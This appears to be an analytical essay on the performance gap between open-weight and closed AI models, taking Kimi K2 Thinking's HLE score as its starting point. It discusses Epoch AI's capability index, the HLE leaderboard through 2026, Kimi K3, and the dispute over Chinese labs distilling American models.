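K2 Thinking's 44.9% is good evidence that an open-weight model could compete with the best closed models of the time at searching for answers to hard academic questions, but that is only one kind of test. Estimates based on wider sets of tasks mostly put open models several months behind, both in November 2025 and through 2026.

### The reactions in November 2025

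Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a principal research scientist at IBM, was among the most enthusiastic. On a podcast that IBM wrote up that month, she called the release "a challenge to the entire closed AI economy". She argued that if the best model in the world has open weights, AI's centre of gravity moves from secret models to shared ones. K2 Thinking didn't clearly meet that condition, since GPT-5 still led it by a point on Artificial Analysis's index and by far more on long programming tasks. But El Maghraoui also argued that businesses could now run top-tier reasoning in-house at much lower cost, and that only requires a model close to the best. Her colleague Aaron Baughman wanted to see an independent assessment.

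Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, thought it "pretty true" that they had never been closer to the best closed models. But in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, he guessed that open models were still "4-6+ months" behind in raw performance, and gave reasons why the gap looked smaller.

One reason for doubt was that Chinese labs release their models faster, while Anthropic sometimes takes months. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day, but one releases its model after two weeks and the other after three months, the first will seem to be ahead for more than two months.

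Lambert also thought that Chinese labs mastered the key benchmarks first and everyday uses later. The big American companies had many internal tests based on what their users do, and Chinese labs had less of that feedback. He expected this to change. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen models once had a reputation for chasing benchmarks and were now "legitimately fantastic".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly writes about new AI models, was more sceptical. He expected K2 Thinking to do worse on practical tasks than its scores implied, and warned that people who compare open and closed models usually pick the open model's best benchmark. He was also struck by how little people were discussing the model. The lack of discussion in the first week is fairly weak evidence for his view, because Moonshot's servers were overloaded, but the low download figures a month later also support it.

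In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, some users also complained to Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, that the model's rankings did not match their own experience. Yang replied that the company had put absolute performance first and would work on efficiency and consistency in later versions.

Investors barely reacted to K2 Thinking. Xu (2025), in *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, pointed out that Nvidia's shares did not repeat the 17% one-day fall that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. He also named Cursor, Airbnb and UiPath as American companies already building on Chinese open models, and said that many start-ups had privately told him they were too. So open models could win customers without reaching the frontier.

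These people were partly answering different questions. El Maghraoui was reacting to a few headline benchmarks. Lambert was estimating what the labs could build, including models they had not released. That estimate matters to a government but not to someone choosing a model to use today. Mowshowitz cared most about whether the model was useful in practice. All three could be right, since K2 Thinking could lead on HLE while being six months behind the best unreleased model and disappointing its users.

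Reports that K2 Thinking cost only $4.6 million to train made the release seem more dramatic. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes Yang as saying this "is not an official number". Yang added that the cost is hard to quantify because much of it goes on research and experiments. A figure for the final training run alone would leave out that work, along with salaries and the cost of the original Kimi K2. The broader claim that Moonshot used far less computing power than OpenAI has better support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training computation, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

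### Measuring the gap with many benchmarks

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so a simple average wouldn't work. The index instead uses item response theory, a statistical method for relating test-takers' ability to the difficulty of questions, as the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

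Epoch AI gives each model a single number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to match the real scores as closely as possible. One unusually good result, like K2 Thinking's on HLE, won't raise a model's rating much if its other results are ordinary.

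Epoch AI published these ratings in May 2026:

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
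| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Closed | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |

K2 Thinking's rating is 4.4 points below GPT-5's and slightly below o3's, which OpenAI released almost seven months before K2 Thinking. The intervals overlap a lot, so K2 Thinking wasn't necessarily worse than o3, and its gap with GPT-5 is uncertain too.

November 2025 also doesn't stand out in the table as the time when open models were closest to closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was 1.6 points behind Grok 4 when both were new in July 2025, a smaller gap than the one between K2 Thinking and GPT-5 in November. Epoch AI had also rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024. The intervals are too wide to rank these moments with confidence.

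To convert the ratings into a lag in months, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then looked back for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark results many times and refitting the index each time. If the open model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

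The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher rating. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) for the period since January 2023. The two estimates cover different periods and use somewhat different methods, so they are not good evidence that the gap grew.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

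The first of these effects could be large. The WeirdML team's *how far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to reach score thresholds that closed models had already crossed. By this measure, open models in 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag was smallest around DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. HLE's questions are public, so it belongs with the benchmarks on which open models look closer. However, some of the private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap. For instance, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could have helped its closed models reach the thresholds sooner.

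The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and a September estimate that they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute treats this lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar capabilities without the same safeguards.

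### The race on Humanity's Last Exam

K2 Thinking led on HLE for twelve days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro and reported 45.8% with tools. Google tested on the full set, where scores tend to be a little lower than on the text-only questions used for K2 Thinking, so its lead on the same questions would probably have been more than 0.9 points.

Zoom keeps a leaderboard of scores that developers have reported for models with tools. These are some of its full-set results:

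| Release | Model | Weights | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 45.8 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Closed | 50.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open | 50.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 53.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 58.7 |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 64.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 54.0 |
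| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 64.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open | 56.0 |

Moonshot nearly repeated its November result in January, when Kimi K2.5 scored 0.2 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, effectively a tie. The only higher score on the leaderboard at the time was 53.0%, for Zoom's system. Claude Opus 4.6 passed K2.5 nine days later.

After that, the closed models' lead grew. GPT-5.4 Pro had been above 54.0% for more than six weeks when Kimi K2.6 reached that score, and above 56.0% for over four months when K3 did. Excluding OpenAI's Pro models changes little, because Claude Mythos Preview had passed K3's score three months before K3 reached it. The best Kimi score rose by 5.8 points between January and July, while the best closed score in the table rose by 14.7 points between December and April.

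The gap on HLE therefore depends heavily on when it is measured. In January 2026 it might have seemed to have vanished, but in July it would have been three or four months. The developers reported all these scores themselves, using different tools and filters for leaked answers, so small differences mean little, though the 8.5-point difference between K3 and Claude Fable 5 is harder to dismiss.

By mid-2026, a score of 45% was no longer unusual for an open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored 48.2% on the full set and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro 48.0%, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, had scored 46.0%.

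The leaderboard's last update was on 23 July 2026, and interest in the original exam has faded since. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE as a "legacy" evaluation. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that models answer without tools, accounts for a tenth of the total weight in the company's main index.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

K3, a stronger model than K2 Thinking, revived the argument of November 2025. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in July 2026 that people had been debating a gap of six to nine months, and that K3 had cut it to "say 3-5 months". He ranked K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. His new range overlaps with the 4–6 months or more he gave for K2 Thinking, so the two estimates are only weak evidence that the gap narrowed.

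In scaling01's analysis, K3's distance from the American frontier depended heavily on the index used. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary ECI rating of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from early results. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 was very good at, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

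All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the open model's current level. Another measure is how long open models will need to match today's best closed model. Scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ratings and estimated that they would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. This second gap can be much longer than the first when the best closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026. Estimates of it are also more speculative, because they assume that the trend will continue.

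Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), at the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, are more optimistic about open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and time how long an open model took to match the first closed model of each era. This took about 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, which work through long tasks with tools. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

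Three eras are a small sample, and the measure leaves out the closed labs' progress in the meantime. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, but by then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues also found that K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute that preference partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks, much as Lambert and Mowshowitz had argued about K2 Thinking.

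They give figures for how long closed labs waited to release models after training them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable. Delays like these are about as long as many estimates of the whole gap between open and closed models, so comparing only released models could hide a large part of the closed labs' lead.

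### The dispute over distillation

If Chinese developers are catching up, one possible reason is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs less than developing the same abilities from scratch, though it can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do.

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their own models' outputs.

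For the same report, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

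An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

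The documents show that Chinese researchers have distilled American models, but not how much of the leading Chinese companies' progress this explains. The dispute is about how much, and there is little published evidence on it. Scaling01 noticed that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, and considered distillation as a cause. But scaling01 also thought this was a poor way to tell when distillation began, since catching up is generally easier than leading and developers can train specifically for the skills that a public index tests.

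Lambert argued that K3's quality showed distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". This seems too confident, because he noted in the same article that a student model can outperform its teacher. He had better evidence in Moonshot's account of K3's training efficiency, which attributed a roughly 2.5-fold gain over Kimi K2 to changes in architecture and training methods. Copying answers from another model would not produce a new architecture. Borrowing also goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

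None of this shows how K2 Thinking got its 44.9%. The US authorities made their accusation ten months after K2 Thinking's release, and K3 has a different design. Distillation could have helped K2 Thinking learn to reason or use tools, but outsiders can't confirm that or rule it out without the training data.
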